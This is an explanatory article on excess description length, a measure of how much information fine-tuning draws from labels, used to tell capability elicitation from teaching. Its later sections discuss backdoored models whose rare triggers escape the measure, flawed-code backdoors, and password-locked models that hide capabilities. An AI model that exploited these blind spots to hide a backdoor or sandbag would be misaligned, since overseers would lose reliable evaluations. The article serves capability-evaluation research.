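The calculation starts with prequential coding, a method that grew out of the statistician Philip Dawid's work in the 1980s. Each training example has an input, such as a question, and a label, such as its answer. For each example in turn, the model predicts the label, the tester records the label's codelength, and the model then trains on that example. The prequential codelength is the sum of these codelengths.

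Donoway and colleagues explain the sum as the length of a message from Alice to Bob. Alice has the questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same starting model and training program. Alice compresses the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model, and both train on it, so their models stay identical. They repeat this for each answer. At the end, Bob has Alice's fine-tuned model, although she never sent him any weights. Further passes through the data add nothing to the message, because Bob already has the answers.

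Such messages can be short. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compressed the labels of a set of handwritten digits to about 4,100 bits, 2.1% of their original size. The network they trained in the process recognized 99.5% of new digits.

Part of the message describes details of particular answers that even the trained model can't predict. To remove this part, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

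EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the codelength of the i-th label just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average codelength per label on new examples. On a graph of the loss during the first pass, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at L.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples and finish with a loss of 1 bit per example. The first model's loss is 5 bits on the first example and 1 bit on each of the others, so the message takes 5 + 999 = 1,004 bits. At the final loss, 1,000 new examples would take 1,000 bits, so EDL is 4 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly from 5 bits to 1 over the 1,000 examples. It averages 3 bits, so the message takes about 3,000 bits and EDL is about 2,000. Both models improved by the same amount, but the second needed about 500 times as much information from the data.

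An earlier measure, from *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020), subtracts a target loss chosen in advance and takes the area between the loss curve and that target. If the data run out before the model reaches the target, this method gives only a lower limit. EDL instead subtracts the loss the model reached, so a tester can calculate it from ordinary training records with any amount of data. But EDL can also be small because the training failed.

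*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) subtracts the final model's codelength for the training labels. The resulting measure counts memorized labels as information in the model, while EDL excludes them because memorizing one answer doesn't help with a new question.

EDL is also not the size of a file that anyone could turn back into a model. Qiu and colleagues call a closely related subtraction a non-rigorous estimate for this reason. Finzi and colleagues estimate the structure in a dataset from the area above the final loss. They found that this estimate was typically larger than the one from a rigorous code, although the two correlated well.

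### Random labels and the condition for a positive EDL

Suppose the answers to 1,000 questions are coin flips. The model needs 1 bit for each label before training on it, and at best 1 bit per label on new questions afterwards, so EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues offer this as a check on the method, because it means a clearly positive EDL requires some pattern in the data.

The check assumes that the model's predictions on new questions stay uncertain. As with random strings, a model that has memorized coin-flip labels may be overconfident on new ones. At 90% confidence, encoding a new label takes 1.74 bits on average, and EDL is about −740 bits.

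Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero in expectation if training is population-monotonic, meaning that no training step raises the model's expected loss on new data, on average over the random choice of examples. A label the model hasn't trained on yet is as hard to predict, on average, as any new label. EDL therefore adds up the differences between the model's loss at each stage and its final loss, and under this condition none of those differences is negative on average. Too high a learning rate or training until the model overfits can break the condition. Even when the condition holds, a single measurement can be slightly negative by chance.

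### How one example can settle so much

A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it considers these equally likely, encoding one example with the answer "4" takes log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits. After training on that example, a model that can already add may answer every other sum correctly, even though the example adds at most 1.58 bits to EDL.

A yes-or-no label can also carry more than one bit if it is surprising enough. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them answers "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" label would provide 10 bits and settle which rule is right. But the chance of a "yes" is only 1 in 1,024, so the label provides about 0.01 bits on average. Under Shannon's theory, a label can't carry more information about the rule, on average, than its own entropy, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken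 when they write that it can. Their account of elicitation doesn't need this claim, because a few bits are enough to choose among a few abilities the model already has.

Teaching usually involves many separate pieces. In another of the paper's toy models, a task has K pieces, each example uses one of them at random, and the model learns a piece the first time it comes up. The table compares tasks with 1 and 100 missing pieces, when learning a piece saves 4 bits on every example that uses it:

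| Training examples | EDL per example, 1 missing piece | EDL per example, 100 missing pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

With one missing piece, total EDL stays at 4 bits, so EDL per example only falls as the dataset grows. With 100 pieces, the early examples don't help much on new ones, because most new examples use pieces the model hasn't learned. EDL per example therefore rises at first, peaks at about 1.8 examples per piece, and then falls as more examples use pieces the model already knows. Total EDL levels off at 400 bits. A tester who tried only large datasets would see a falling curve in both cases and might mistake teaching for elicitation.

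### How an answer format can mislead

Examples partly teach a model how to lay out an answer. Suppose every label reads "The answer is", followed by a digit. The fixed words take 20 bits the first time and almost nothing after that. The model can't work out the digit, so each digit takes 3.3 bits throughout. EDL is 20 bits whether there are 10 examples or 100, so EDL per example falls from 2 bits to 0.2. That curve falls just as it does in elicitation, even though the model is still guessing the digit.

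If the model eventually learns the task, the curve may fall while the model picks up the format and rise later. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that give the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

### The experiments

*Bits That Count*, the companion paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, looks for these curves in real language models. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks were arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

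As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited a capability, but rose before falling when fine-tuning taught a new one. Elicitation also needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. When the experimenters shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped to nearly zero, so it wasn't just measuring the amount of training.

Donoway and colleagues summarize a controlled test that varied what a model had learned before the measurement. The experimenters first taught the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then fine-tuned it on the main task. The curve for the main task fell, as in elicitation, whereas it rose, as in teaching, when the model hadn't had the earlier lesson. The earlier lesson also made the information thresholds about 10 to 100 times lower. This is the best evidence that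 EDL responds to prior knowledge, because a comparison between two different tasks could reflect how hard each one is. But the experimenters had taught the skill openly and recently, so the test doesn't show what happens when a skill is buried or deliberately hidden.

In the experiments, adapters began to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once EDL per trainable parameter passed a threshold. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Limited capacity might explain the teaching threshold, since adapters filled with random strings held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. It can't easily explain the elicitation threshold, where an adapter would be nearly empty by that measure. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause of both thresholds open.

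### What a low EDL shows

EDL is most useful when a few examples produce a large improvement. The answers to ten four-option questions supply at most about 20 bits to a model that starts by guessing evenly. If training on those answers raises the model's score on thousands of new chemistry questions from 25% to 90%, the chemistry can't have come from the answers. A low EDL without an improvement isn't evidence of a hidden capability, since a model that learns nothing also has an EDL of about zero.

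A few bits are enough to teach some skills, such as reversing every yes-or-no answer. This exception hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because outsiders could get the same result with just as few examples, whether the examples elicit the skill or teach it.

A more serious gap is that EDL counts only the information in the labels. Bob starts with all the questions, so EDL leaves out anything a model can learn from them. A tester who wants to show that a skill was already present should keep material that could teach the skill out of the questions.

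For arbitrary facts, a tester can train a model on some of them and ask about others, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, with their identifiers. After fine-tuning, the model gave the right identifier for 5.8% of the terms it had originally got wrong that weren't in the fine-tuning data. For almost all of these newly correct terms, it had sometimes produced the right identifier before fine-tuning, when the experimenters sampled its answers with a lot of randomness. Since learning one identifier is little help in guessing another, the model probably held most of these facts already.

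### What the test can miss

A tester needs examples of a capability to measure EDL. Someone worried about a particular kind of cyberattack can collect worked solutions, but this isn't possible for a capability nobody has thought of. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning will take further work.

The formula averages over inputs, so rare behaviour has little effect on the result. If a rule saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs, learning it improves the expected loss by only π × Δ bits per example. Suppose a behaviour appears on one request in a million, and learning it would save 100 bits each time. In a dataset of 10,000 requests, it would add at most about 1 bit to EDL on average. If the codelengths of the other labels typically vary by 1 bit, the total varies by about 100 bits by chance. The dataset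 also has a 99% chance of containing no requests with the trigger.

A tester who knew the trigger could build a dataset around it, but would hardly need EDL to find the backdoor. Studying the triggered behaviour alone doesn't help much either. A few examples could probably get any good coding model to write flawed code, so a low EDL for that skill wouldn't distinguish an ordinary model from a backdoored one, which differs in when it writes flawed code.

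### Whether a high EDL shows that a capability was absent

A high EDL shows that one training procedure drew a lot of information from one set of examples, but a better procedure might have needed much less. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL depends on the training method by comparing two runs that differ only in learning rate. In the example with 1,000 labels, a poor learning rate could turn a sudden drop in loss into a gradual one and raise EDL from 4 bits to 2,000, even though the starting model had the same abilities.

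A 2024 forum post, *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation*, argues that the format and phrasing of training documents can also significantly affect how well a model learns a behaviour, even when the information stays the same. Its author fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose chess moves. One version of the training examples presented the game so far in standard chess notation, and another presented it as a conversation in which the user and the assistant took turns to move. A model that has learned chess mainly from written game records may have to learn a new notation from examples in an unfamiliar format before it can show its skill.

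Some knowledge is hard to build on even when a model can recall it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examined 70 relations in 11 models. A relation links things of one kind to things of another, as "capital of" links cities to countries. The experimenters built a new relation on each old one and fine-tuned the models on it. The new relation tended to generalize better when a linear formula could easily read the old facts from the model's internal state, and this readability mattered more than how accurately the model recalled them. In one 2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between readability and generalization was 0.93. A model can therefore hold the relevant facts in a form that ordinary fine-tuning barely uses, and a tester who sees the resulting slow learning could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning taught the model a new capability.

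A capability can also be mostly present already. If a model has 99 of the 100 pieces that a task requires and the last one takes thousands of bits to learn, EDL will be high, because it measures how much the model had to learn and not how much it already had.

A high EDL can't prove that a capability is absent, just as a long program can't prove that no shorter one exists. But it is evidence of absence if the tester has tried hard to lower it. If several well-tuned procedures and several formats all give a high EDL, and the curve rises at first each time, the capability is probably either missing or hard to bring out by fine-tuning.

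A tester can check how far to trust this result by running the same procedures on a similar model that has the capability but hides it, such as one of the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built. If EDL is high there too, the procedures can't distinguish a hidden capability from a missing one. If it is low, the tester can trust them somewhat more, though a capability that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out than one locked behind a password.
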